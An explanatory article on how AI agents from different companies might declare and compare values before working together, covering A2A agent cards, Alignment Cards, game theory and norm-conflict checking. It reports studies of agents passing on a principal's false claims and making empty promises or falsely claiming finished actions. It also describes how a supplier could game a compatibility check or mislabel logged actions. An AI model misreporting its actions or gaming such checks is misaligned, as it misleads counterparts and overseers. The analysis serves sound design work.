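# Negotiating value compatibility between agents before they interact

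## What agents exchange before they work together

In value-compatibility negotiation, two software agents with different owners find out, before they start a joint task, whether their aims and rules of conduct let them work together, and settle terms where those differ. It draws on game theory and on multi-agent systems research, the branch of computer science that studies programs acting alongside or against one another. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) traces the formal study of negotiating agents to the mid-1990s. Companies now give purchasing and scheduling to agents that run on large language models. Those agents meet agents that another company built on another model, with instructions that nobody outside that company has seen.

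IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a typical case in which one agent notices that a product is running low and alerts a second agent, which contacts outside suppliers' agents and orders more. The ordering agent can do this without knowing how a supplier's agent will treat the information it receives. That hardly matters when the order is for a box of screws, but it does when the ordering agent has to share information that could hurt its owner.

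### The vocabulary

An agent here is a program that chooses actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which every agent serves the same principal from those in which agents coordinate for several principals. Agents in the second kind of system also compete, because their principals want partly different things.

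An example helps distinguish several other terms that are easy to confuse. A pump manufacturer wants a foundry to cast its pump housings. The manufacturer's agent could send the foundry's agent data on what the manufacturer pays for metal, machining and labour on each part. The foundry could then use those figures to propose a cheaper design.

| Term | Meaning | The foundry's agent |
|---|---|---|
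| Capability | Something an agent is able to do | It can read a cost sheet and work out a quote |
| Preference | A ranking of one outcome above another | It would rather win a two-year contract than a single batch |
| Value | Something an agent's choices give weight to | It gives weight to confidentiality, and also to speed |
| Norm | A rule about what an agent must, may or must not do in stated conditions | It must delete a customer's cost data within thirty days of quoting |
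| Commitment | An obligation one agent owes another to bring something about if a condition holds | If the data arrives by Friday, it owes the buyer's agent a redesign within a week |

One value can outweigh another. The foundry's agent may care about confidentiality and still forward the cost sheet to a subcontractor because the job is urgent. A norm leaves less room for judgment, since the agent either deleted the file by day thirty or did not. The deletion rule covers every customer, while the Friday commitment is owed to one buyer, who can complain if the redesign never comes.

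A declaration is a message in which an agent states its values, norms or intentions to another agent. Two agents are compatible when each does better by working with the other than by declining, given how both will actually behave. They need not value the same things, so a buyer that cares about price and a foundry that cares about steady work may suit each other well. Matching declarations don't guarantee compatibility, because an agent may not act as it declared. For example, a foundry can declare confidentiality and then sell the buyer's cost sheet.

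### From declaration to binding terms

The full procedure has six steps: declare, compare, judge credibility, check, negotiate, bind.

Each agent first declares its values and the norms it follows, then checks the other's declaration for conflicts with its own. For example, the buyer might insist on deletion within thirty days while the foundry keeps customer files for a year. Even if the declarations are compatible, the buyer's agent must judge whether the foundry's is credible, since a foundry that sells cost sheets has an incentive to send the same declaration as one that protects them. If the agent is not convinced, it checks the declaration against something harder to fake, such as an audit, a record of past dealings or signed evidence of the software the foundry runs. The two sides then negotiate their remaining differences; the foundry might get sixty days of storage in return for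 a lower price. Finally, they commit to the terms through a contract, a deposit or another arrangement that makes breaking them impossible or unprofitable.

Real exchanges need not follow this order. A deposit that covers the buyer's whole loss makes much of the checking unnecessary, and haggling can reveal a conflict that neither agent declared.

Skipping the third step can cause problems, as Chugh and colleagues observed in a scheduling experiment. Agents for students and a professor had to arrange meetings, and the researchers had one agent falsely tell another that an appointment had been cancelled. The receiving agents treated the claim as sufficient reason to change their calendars, sometimes after remarking that it was unverified. The models refused direct requests to lie, but an agent would pass on false information if its own dishonest principal presented it as fact. A declaration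 can therefore be false even when the agent that sends it is not lying.

### What the connection standards carry

Two open standards handle much of the technical connection between agents and the outside world. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Its latest version is dated 28 July 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other, in April 2025. That June, Google handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The pump manufacturer's agent would use MCP to get the cost sheet from the company's accounts and A2A to send it to the foundry. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, according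 to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, that the current stable version of A2A is 1.0.1 and that 1.1 is a release candidate. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including one Ghumare wrote, is now wrong at the field level.

An A2A exchange begins with an Agent Card, a structured file that an agent's owner publishes at a fixed place on its web domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required entries as a name, a description, a version number, the addresses and transport methods for reaching the agent, its technical capabilities, its input and output formats, and its skills. Optional entries include the provider and a digital signature. The "capabilities" entry covers technical features such as streaming, while what the agent can do for a user or another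 agent is listed under "skills". Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, the reference page for a trimmed version of the card, describes a skill as a set of actions the agent is "highly likely to succeed at".

After reading the card, the first agent authenticates itself and sends a message. The second agent either answers at once or opens a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier. The task moves through states such as working, completed or rejected. It can also pause in a state called "input required" until the first agent supplies more information, and Rijo notes that mid-task negotiation happens in this state. The second agent returns the task's output, such as a document, as an artifact.

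The foundry's card might list one skill, quoting for cast parts, with a one-sentence description and a few sample requests. No standard entry covers values or norms. A foundry that guards cost data and one that resells it could publish identical, accurate cards, because both need an agent that can read a cost sheet.

Capabilities are also easier to check than values. The buyer can test the quoting skill by asking for a quote, but resale happens afterwards, on the foundry's side, where the buyer can't see it through A2A. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a caller gets the card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies have good reasons to want this opacity, since few would let a customer's software read their agent's memory, but it also hides the evidence about the agent's values.

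A foundry could write "we never share customer data" in the description field of its agent card. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how an assistant built by engineers at the data company Eon uses such cards. The assistant turns each card into a tool description, which a model reads to decide which agent gets the next question, so the foundry's promise would work as advertising copy. The Eon team also found that A2A has no standard field for the asker's identity. They needed one because their definitions of business terms vary with the asker's role, so they put the user's identity in the conversation identifier. That works for Eon because it controls both ends of the exchange, but neither a buyer nor a foundry does.

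A signed card lets the buyer confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature doesn't show that the card's statements are true.

Albayaydh and Zhao write that MCP and A2A specify "transport and discovery, not strategic correctness", so neither standard guarantees that two negotiating agents will reach an efficient deal, that each will end up at least as well off as with no deal, or that agents will benefit from being honest. Chugh and colleagues found that even honest agents can fail to coordinate. In one set-up, a professor's agent had to find a single meeting time with several teaching assistants' agents, holding a separate conversation with each. A group that mixed two models failed in every run with three or more assistants, because the agents either kept exchanging messages without agreeing or booked different people for different times. Letting the professor's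 agent see all its conversations together raised success with seven assistants from 0% to 90%, so much of that failure came from the agent's lack of memory across conversations. When the researchers moved all the agents into a group channel, the agents talked over one another, and the researchers concluded that agents probably need shared norms about who speaks when, and about what.

A2A allows extensions. Eon wrote one that records where an answer's figures came from, and another could carry a declaration of values. The Agent Alignment Protocol is one proposal for what such a declaration should contain. The foundry's promise would then have a dedicated field, but the buyer would still have to decide whether to believe it.

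### Cheap talk, equilibrium and two games

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the receiver. The foundry's line about customer data is cheap talk. Such messages can still be useful when the sender has no reason to lie, as when a foundry tells the buyer's driver which gate is open. They become less informative as the sender's interests move away from the receiver's, and the theory of cheap talk describes how much information they can still convey.

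Game theorists predict what agents will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can therefore persist even when it is bad for everyone.

Two small games show why a promise can be useful in one situation but worthless in another. In each, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

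| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

Two companies' agents that swap sales forecasts can face a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means sending an accurate forecast and defecting means sending a doctored one. If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which earns each agent 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. Promising to send an accurate forecast doesn't change this, because an agent that believes the promise still earns more by defecting.

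Language models mostly play the game as textbook theory predicts. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defected in one-shot games of this family, with their reasoning mode on or off. The six models in the study averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation).

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch hares alone. In a commercial version, two small foundries can each reserve capacity for a large joint order (cooperate) or chase local jobs (defect). If both reserve, each earns 5. If only one reserves, it earns nothing, and the other has the local market to itself and earns 3. If both chase local jobs, they compete and earn 1 each. The best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, which earns 5 rather than 3, and the best reply to defection is to defect,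 which earns 1 rather than 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and what an agent should do depends on what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 5*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Cooperation is better once *p* exceeds one third, so a message that raises *p* past that point changes the outcome.

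Values enter these games through the payoffs. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma adds the other side's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, since the exploited side gets 0. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. If *w* is above two thirds, cooperating is worth more in both cases. An agent that could show its counterpart that it has such a weight would give it important information, but merely announcing the weight is more cheap talk.

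### The buyer's decision in numbers

The pump manufacturer's agent must decide whether to share the cost data with a foundry it has never dealt with. Suppose 70% of such suppliers keep the data confidential and 30% resell it. The manufacturer gains 10 from a cheaper design if the supplier keeps the data confidential, but loses 40 if the supplier resells it, because competitors learn its costs. If the agent doesn't share the data, the payoff is 0.

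Let *p* be the probability that this supplier is confidential. The expected value of sharing is

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. The threshold is high because the possible loss is four times the possible gain. On the prior odds, with *p* at 0.7, sharing is worth 7 − 12 = −5, so the buyer's agent declines.

The buyer's agent declines to share its data even though seven in ten suppliers would keep it safe. If the agent already knew each supplier's type, it would share only with the confidential ones and average 0.7 × 10 = 7 per supplier instead of 0. Information about a supplier's type is therefore worth at most 7 to the buyer. To gain any of that value, the agent needs evidence that raises its confidence in a particular supplier from 0.7 to above 0.8, but resellers also have an incentive to provide such evidence.

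## Writing a declaration another agent can use

The foundry's declaration has to be specific enough that the foundry could break it before the buyer's agent can judge whether it is credible. "We respect your data" is too vague because nobody can name an act that would break it. A useful declaration lets the receiver predict what the sender will do in a particular situation.

### Labels, rankings, rules and utility functions

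| Form | What the foundry's agent might declare | What the buyer's agent can predict, if the declaration is true |
|---|---|---|
| Value label | Confidentiality | Secrecy will count for something in the foundry's choices |
| Ranked values | Confidentiality above speed | Which of the two will usually win when they conflict |
| Conditional norm | After quoting, delete the customer's cost data within thirty days | One act in one stated situation |
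| Forbidden action | Never resell customer data | One act that will not happen in any situation |
| Utility function | A number for every possible outcome | The choice in any situation, given the agent's options and beliefs |

A label is easy to send, but the receiver learns little from it. A ranking is more informative, though less than it seems. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's value system as a set of weights. The agent scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by that value's weight and adds up the results.

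Suppose the foundry can either send the buyer's cost sheet to a subcontractor or do the work in-house. Subcontracting scores 1 on speed and 0.4 on confidentiality, while in-house work scores 0.2 on speed and 1 on confidentiality. If confidentiality has weight *w* and speed has weight 1 − *w*, subcontracting totals 1 − 0.6*w* and in-house work totals 0.2 + 0.8*w*. In-house work scores higher only if *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A foundry that gives confidentiality a weight of 0.55 can therefore truthfully declare that it ranks confidentiality above speed and still send the cost sheet to the subcontractor.

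Norms and forbidden actions avoid this problem because they name acts, but they cover only the acts they name. A foundry that never resells customer data might still give it to a sister company for free.

A practical declaration has to combine a few broad labels with rules about the acts the other side most fears. This combination can leave gaps that a utility function would not, but nobody has written a utility function for a typical purchasing agent, and a foundry that published its own would reveal to every customer the lowest price it would accept.

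### The Alignment Card

Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* defines a structured file of this kind, called an Alignment Card. An agent's owner can link the file from the agent's A2A card through an extra entry named "alignment". Mnemom's sample card describes a shopping assistant. The foundry could fill one in like this:

| Field | What it holds | The foundry's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and principal | The agent's identifier, whom it acts for and on what authority | An identifier on the foundry's web domain; acts for the foundry by delegated authority |
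| Declared values | Labels for what the agent gives weight to | Principal's benefit, confidentiality, fast quotes |
| Conflicts | Practices that clash with those values | Resale of customer data |
| Bounded actions | What the agent may do on its own | Read a cost sheet, propose a redesign, send a quote |
| Escalation triggers | Conditions in which the agent must refer a decision upwards, with a reason | A quote above $50,000; a subcontractor asks for the cost sheet |
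| Forbidden actions | What the agent must never do | Resell customer data |
| Audit commitment | The format of the agent's decision log, how long the owner keeps it and whether others can query it | The protocol's own AP-Trace format; ninety days; yes |

The first declared value on Mnemom's sample card is "principal_benefit", and Mnemom presents the protocol as a way to find out whether an agent serves its principal's interests. But a foundry's agent that serves the foundry perfectly might resell the cost data because the foundry would profit. For protection against this, the buyer has to rely on the rest of the card, especially the list of forbidden actions.

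Mnemom's software matches entries in that list to actions by name. The entry "search" matches an action called "search", and "exec: execute shell commands" matches one called "exec". If the foundry's agent logs a sale of the cost data as "send_report", the name will not match "resell_customer_data". The buyer therefore relies on the foundry to name its actions honestly as well as to list them.

The foundry's rule about deleting data within thirty days is harder to place, because the sample card has no field for a duty with a deadline. Escalation triggers come closest to conditional norms, since each pairs a condition with an action, but in the sample that action is to refer a decision to someone else. The ninety days in the audit commitment apply to the log, which could work against the buyer. Log entries include a free-text reason for each decision, and if those reasons quote the buyer's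 costs, the foundry will hold some of the data two months longer than its own rule allows.

Triggers can also reveal too much. The shopping assistant on the sample card refers any purchase above 100 to its principal, so a seller that reads the card knows that a price of 99 will probably go through without human review.

Mnemom calls AAP "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol" and warns that an agent can produce perfect logs while acting against its principal. A "verified" result means only that the logged behaviour was consistent with the card, not that the card's values are good or the outcome was beneficial. The logs only sample decision points, so they can miss important reasoning between entries. Mnemom has tested the protocol only on agents built on transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most important for the buyer, the compatibility check compares declared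 values and doesn't establish that either agent holds them or will act on them. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, dates version 0.5.0 of the software to February, and Mnemom kept the same card fields and warnings in version 0.6.2.

### Published behaviour documents

Some agents come with a declaration that their owners did not write. Companies that develop language models publish documents about how they want the models to behave, and a counterpart can read these before negotiation starts. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In October 2026, as OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment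 in situations their instructions don't cover. The drawback for a counterpart is that values help it predict how a model will generally behave better than what the model will do in a particular case.

If the foundry's agent runs on an OpenAI model, the Model Spec has the advantage that the foundry can't edit it to win a customer, as it could its own card. But the Model Spec describes the model, and the buyer is dealing with an agent that has instructions from the foundry, which the buyer can't see. Within OpenAI's firm boundaries, the model should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want, so two foundries with opposite policies on resale could run the same model. A model that would refuse to lie may also pass on a false promise that its principal has presented as fact, as in the scheduling experiment by Chugh and colleagues.

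The Agent Alignment Protocol's author, who posts on Hacker News as alexgarden, has a different complaint about system prompts and the Model Spec: they give a model instructions, but nobody can use them to confirm that the model complied. An Alignment Card is meant to be better because software can compare it with the agent's later conduct. Until someone makes that comparison, the card has no such advantage, because it is also just text from an interested party.

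### Agreeing on what the words mean

Suppose the buyer and the foundry both declare confidentiality. The buyer's agent takes this to mean that nobody outside the foundry will see the cost sheet, while the foundry's agent counts regular subcontractors as part of the foundry. Both declarations are honest and they match, but subcontractors may see a cost sheet that the buyer expected to stay inside the foundry.

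Alex Ray's *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* divides the sharing of values into two tasks. In ontology transmission, one agent conveys the objects and concepts it uses to describe the world. In value assignment, it conveys how much it values those things relative to one another. For the foundry, the first task includes settling who is an outsider, whether the total price of a part counts as cost data or only the breakdown does, and whether a file that survives in a backup counts as deleted. Knowing that the foundry puts confidentiality above speed helps only after these points are settled.

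Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's weights from what they call grounding, the function that determines how well an option satisfies a value in a particular domain. In the earlier calculation, the subcontractor option scored 0.4 on confidentiality. If the foundry regards its subcontractors as insiders, it might score the same option at 0.9, and the subcontractor's total becomes 1 − 0.1*w*. Working in-house then wins only if *w* is above 8/9, or about 0.89. A foundry that gives confidentiality a weight of 0.8 would keep the sheet in-house under the buyer's grounding but send it out under its own, so the buyer could know the foundry's weights exactly and still predict the wrong choice.

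Designers of multi-agent systems have long treated agreement on terms as groundwork. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe Agreement Technologies, a research programme from the early 2000s whose architecture has ontology alignment as its bottom layer, with norms, organisations, negotiation and trust built on top. Agents built on language models have an easier start than earlier systems because their models learned from much the same human text. They may still need to define their terms, just as lawyers who share a language define theirs at the start of a contract.

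An agent could also try to learn the other's values from its behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed algorithms that infer both groundings and weights from demonstrations, and tested them in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. But many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a foundry that has gone a year without leaking cost data might be committed to protecting it, or might not yet have had a good offer for it.

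Ray suggests that sharing values is a good first step for two agents that must live with each other. One reader replied that this is a strong claim and that sharing values this way can be exploited. If an agent takes the other's stated values at face value, the other can send a version altered so that the equilibria of the resulting game favour the sender. For example, a foundry that could delete files after thirty days without any loss might declare that it badly needs to keep them for a year, then "concede" the point in return for a higher price. The same reader considered making both agents commit to their stated values in advance, but this helps only partly, because an agent can predict what the other will state and tailor its own statement to that.

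### Giving reasons along with values

Even a shared set of definitions leaves cases that neither agent foresaw. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the two usual ways of representing values both handle such cases badly. Utility functions and preference orderings record that an agent prefers one outcome to another, but not why. Plain text, the form of the Model Spec and most system prompts, can include reasons but imposes no structure on them. In their example, a model instructed to be helpful gets a request for the answers to a take-home exam. It could conclude that helping means giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without the answers.

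Their alternative is "thick models of value", structured representations that restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another, but leave open which values a person or group should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they talk about.

One way to represent a value is by what someone pays attention to when making a choice. Edelman and colleagues describe a study in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with a position, such as that ChatGPT should tell her not to do it because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

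The foundry could expand "confidentiality" in the same way. Its agent might declare that, before disclosing anything, it considers whether a competitor could use the disclosure to work out a customer's costs. If a trade magazine asked the foundry for its average casting prices, no rule on the Alignment Card would cover the request, but the buyer could predict that the agent would check whether the average would reveal any one customer's costs.

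Edelman and colleagues propose that language-model agents make such value-based commitments to each other when they negotiate. They see this as an alternative to exchanging utility functions or source code, which works only for narrower kinds of agent. A value guides conduct in many circumstances, so committing to one could support trust in situations that a list of rules doesn't cover. Each agent could also search more widely for deals that serve both agents' values.

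This is still a proposal. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and they leave open which protocols could "prevent manipulation by agents who falsely claim principled commitments". This gap is serious because a reseller can copy a well-reasoned declaration as easily as a one-word label. A broad declaration also makes a breach harder to prove. If the foundry's agent considers the magazine's request and then releases a revealing average anyway, the foundry can say it paid attention and made a judgment.

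### From private beliefs to public commitments

Researchers designing languages for agents to communicate in argued about a related problem in the 1990s. One of the best known of these languages was KQML, which came out of a DARPA-funded project. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later produced another. Both languages had fixed message types such as "inform" ("tell" in KQML) and "request", and their designers explained what a message meant in terms of the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved.

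Lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) define "request" by the beliefs it requires and the belief it produces. The sender must believe that it wants the action done, that the receiver can do it, and that the receiver believes it can. If the request succeeds, the receiver comes to believe that the sender believes it wants the action done. FIPA (2002) made its library of message types a standard. According to *FIPA-ACL Specifications*, the library has twenty-two message types, each with a precondition and an intended effect written in a formal language about beliefs, intentions and uncertainty.

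These definitions suit agents that cooperate and tell the truth, but they fit commerce badly. Under FIPA's rules, an agent should send an "inform" message only if it believes the statement and doesn't think the recipient already knows it, so an agent that repeats an agreed price to close a deal is misusing the message. The foundry's statement "we keep your data confidential" is a proper "inform" only if the foundry's agent believes it, and the buyer can't check whether it does.

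Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, made this objection in 1998 and developed it in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. Singh argued that nobody can enforce a standard that defines messages by beliefs, because communication is public while beliefs and intentions are private. To check compliance, an outsider would need access to an agent's internal construction, and even that would not be enough, because no accepted theory identified a unique set of beliefs from a program's design. Singh preferred to treat messages as people treat a raised hand at an auction, which counts as a bid whatever the bidder is thinking.

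On this view, sending a message creates commitments. Singh wrote these with a debtor, who owes something, a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it, the group in which they are dealing, and the thing owed. For a trade between two agents, it is more useful to leave out the group and spell out the condition on which the debtor owes the result:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

"I value confidentiality" has no creditor, no condition and no result, so the foundry's agent has to supply them:

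- C(foundry, buyer, the buyer sends cost data, the foundry shows it to nobody except its own employees)
- C(foundry, buyer, the foundry has sent its quote, the foundry deletes every copy within thirty days)

The translation makes the two agents address the question about subcontractors, who are not employees. It also gives the buyer someone to hold responsible and an act to complain about. But neither line would help the buyer predict how the foundry will handle a new kind of request. A declaration of reasons is more useful for that. A careful foundry would send commitments for the acts the buyer fears most and reasons for everything else.

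Singh's approach makes clear what would count as a breach, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will see one. It works best for conduct that shows up in the messages. For instance, if the foundry promises every customer the same price, two customers can compare quotes. But the buyer can't see the foundry resell cost data, however precisely the foundry worded its commitment. Singh also accepts that an agent may break any commitment, so the scheme allows further commitments about what happens if it does.

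### Promises that an agent cannot keep

In Singh's scheme, the sender of a promise commits to the result and also vouches that it intends to bring the result about and is able to. Agents built on language models often can't do what they promise, even when their owners are honest.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when neither the agent's tools nor the software that runs it can carry out the action. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. A chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow makes an empty commitment if it runs only when a user writes to it. The promise is empty from the moment the chatbot makes it, so a checker can detect this without waiting to see whether the reminder arrives.

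A promise can be empty in three ways. The agent may lack the tool, as when it offers to email a summary but has no access to email. It may have no way to run at the promised time. Or someone else may have to carry out the action, as when the agent says "a colleague will call you back" but cannot assign the call to one.

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, including reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember for next time. They tested models on each request in five setups. The first had no tools, and the second had basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across sessions, or passing work to a human team. A response counted as a failure if it contained an empty commitment, falsely claimed the agent had already done something, or promised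 something feasible without making the tool call that would set it up.

Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They failed in 32.8% with basic tools and 14.8% with a scheduler. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4% of responses without tools, mostly because it explained what it couldn't do. When it had a scheduler, the model used it in about a third of responses and often asked for details before acting.

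The exact rates deserve some caution. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. The automatic checker flagged some replies that human annotators accepted, and after allowing for that, Tang and colleagues estimated the open-weight models' failure rate to be at least 31.5%. About half of the requests came from templates written for the study, and these produced more failures than real requests did. The open-weight models failed in 26.2% of responses to requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

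The researchers tried three fixes on the open-weight models. In the first, they told the model in plain sentences what it could and couldn't do after its turn. In the second, they instructed it to call the right tool at once or decline. In the third, they ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite the ones that failed. Each fix risked making the model refuse requests it could have carried out. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

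| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Wrongful refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts takes no extra work, but it helped only when the model had no useful tool. Instructions cut failures more, but they also made models refuse requests for reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies worked best, but it requires running the checker on every reply and generating some replies twice. The rewrite makes a reply more honest but never adds the missing tool call, so the agent doesn't become more capable.

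The promises in this study went to human users, but a promise to another agent also depends on having a system that can carry it out. "We will delete your data within thirty days" requires a process that runs by day thirty. If the foundry's agent runs only when a message arrives, and nobody has scheduled the deletion, the promise is empty even if everyone at the foundry means to honour it. "Our subcontractor will delete its copy too" is empty unless the foundry's agent can require the subcontractor to do so. The buyer's agent can therefore ask which system will delete the file and whether the deletion is already scheduled. The foundry could include the answers in its declaration to make its promise more credible, although a reseller could also schedule a deletion and sell the file before it runs.

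## Comparing two declarations

Once the buyer's agent has the foundry's declaration, it can quickly compare the foundry's values and norms with the buyer's. But the buyer wants to know whether the joint task will leave it better off, and comparing values predicts that less well than it appears to.

### The Value Coherence Handshake

The Agent Alignment Protocol includes a comparison called the Value Coherence Handshake, which Mnemom designed to run before two agents start work together. An agent supplies its own Alignment Card, the other agent's card and the context of the task. The software returns a verdict (compatible or not), a score and a list of any conflicts. If the verdict is "compatible", the agent goes ahead. If not, Mnemom suggests that the agent refer the conflict to the principals or negotiate the scope of the task. A command-line version takes only the two cards, so its verdict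 can't depend on the task.

Mnemom's overview of the protocol doesn't give the formula for the score, or the score at which two cards count as compatible. It does give a threshold of 0.50, but for how closely an entry in an agent's log resembles that agent's own card. Any formula for the handshake has to handle values that appear on only one of the cards. Here are three short cards for trying out two simple rules.

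| | Buyer | Candid foundry | Silent foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared values | Principal's benefit, confidentiality, low cost | Principal's benefit, confidentiality, sharing with subcontractors | Principal's benefit |
| Conflicts with | Data resale, sharing with subcontractors | Data resale | (blank) |

Suppose first that silence is neutral, so two agents conflict only when one declares a value that the other lists as a practice it objects to. The candid foundry fails because it admits to sharing with subcontractors. The silent foundry passes, and would pass with almost any buyer, because it has declared almost nothing that anyone could object to. If the silent foundry is the one that resells cost data, a buyer following this rule would reject the safer supplier and accept the dangerous one.

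Treating silence this way has a reasonable motive, since no card can list everything and a foundry shouldn't fail for forgetting to mention punctuality. But an agent that wants to pass has good reason to leave things out, so economists who study disclosure often treat silence as a bad sign.

A second rule rewards overlap by dividing the number of values the two cards share by the number of distinct values across both cards. The buyer and the candid foundry share two values out of four, for a score of 0.5. The silent foundry shares one out of three, so it now scores lower for its silence, at 0.33. But it can read the buyer's card and copy all three values, which raises its score to 1 and still passes the first rule.

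The overlap score has another flaw, which would remain even if every agent were honest. It counts "principal's benefit" as a shared value, but the principal is the pump manufacturer on the buyer's card and the foundry on the foundry's card. The two agents therefore have opposing goals when they discuss price.

### Similar values and compatible agents

Two foundries could have identical cards, each giving most weight to winning the pump contract. They would get a perfect score on any measure of similarity. But only one can win, and if the buyer asked each to review the other's design, each would gain by finding fault with it.

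Opposite priorities can be an advantage. If a buyer cares more about price and a foundry cares more about steady work, each can give up what matters less to it.

The relevant test is whether each agent gains from the joint activity, given how both will act. A foundry that keeps the cost data confidential passes, since the buyer gains 10 and the foundry gets a chance at the contract. One that resells the data fails because the buyer loses 40, no matter how much the foundry gains. The handshake would still give both foundries the same score if they published the same card.

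Compatibility depends on the task as well as the pair of agents. The reseller may still be a good supplier of screws. Changing the payoffs can also make two agents compatible without changing their values. If a contract made resale cost the foundry more than it earned, even a foundry that cared nothing for confidentiality would keep the file to itself. Tewolde argues more generally that the right infrastructure can make mutually beneficial behaviour rational for agents even if they don't share values.

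Comparing values is still useful to the buyer. A declared conflict is good evidence of a real one, because a foundry rarely gains by inventing an objection that could lose it the deal, unless it wants something to trade away later. Finding no conflict is weaker evidence, for the reasons above.

### Finding conflicts between norms

Norms are easier to compare because each one specifies an act. Designers of normative multi-agent systems, in which agents follow explicit norms, need a way to find norms that conflict. In the basic case, an obligation and a prohibition cover the same act by the same agent, under conditions that can hold at the same time.

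Software can find such a case only if both norms are in a form it can break into parts. Osman's *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* sets a similar requirement for values. The first part of its roadmap for value-aware AI is to learn human values and represent them with formal semantics, meaning definitions precise enough for a program to reason with.

Suppose the buyer insists on its usual deletion rule, and this particular foundry keeps its files on large quotes for a year in case of disputes. Written out in parts, the two norms look like this:

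| | The buyer's requirement | The foundry's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The foundry | The foundry |
| Type | Obligation | Prohibition |
| Act | Delete the customer's cost data | Delete a document used in a quote |
| Condition | The foundry has sent a quote | The foundry has sent a quote above $50,000 |
| Period | Within 30 days of the quote | Until a year after the quote |

A checker compares the two norms row by row. Both bind the foundry, and one requires what the other forbids. The acts overlap because the foundry would use the buyer's cost sheet to work out its quote. The conditions overlap for any quote above $50,000. For a smaller quote, the foundry's norm doesn't apply, so the foundry can delete the file without violating either norm.

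The obligation in the last row has a deadline, which leaves the agent free to choose when to act, so the two periods can overlap without a conflict. If the foundry had to keep files for only twenty days, it could delete the cost sheet on day 25 and obey both norms. Suppose the deadline falls on day *D* and the prohibition lasts through day *K*, both counted from the quote. The norms conflict only if *K* is at least *D*, since the foundry then has no day on which it may delete the file in time. Here *K* is 365 and *D* is 30, so the foundry cannot obey both norms for any large quote.

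This result is much more useful to the two agents than a score such as 0.6, because they can use each row to find a repair. The foundry could keep its own quote and delete the cost sheet, so that the acts no longer overlap. The buyer could accept a later deadline. It could also ask for several quotes below $50,000, although the foundry may regard that as evasion.

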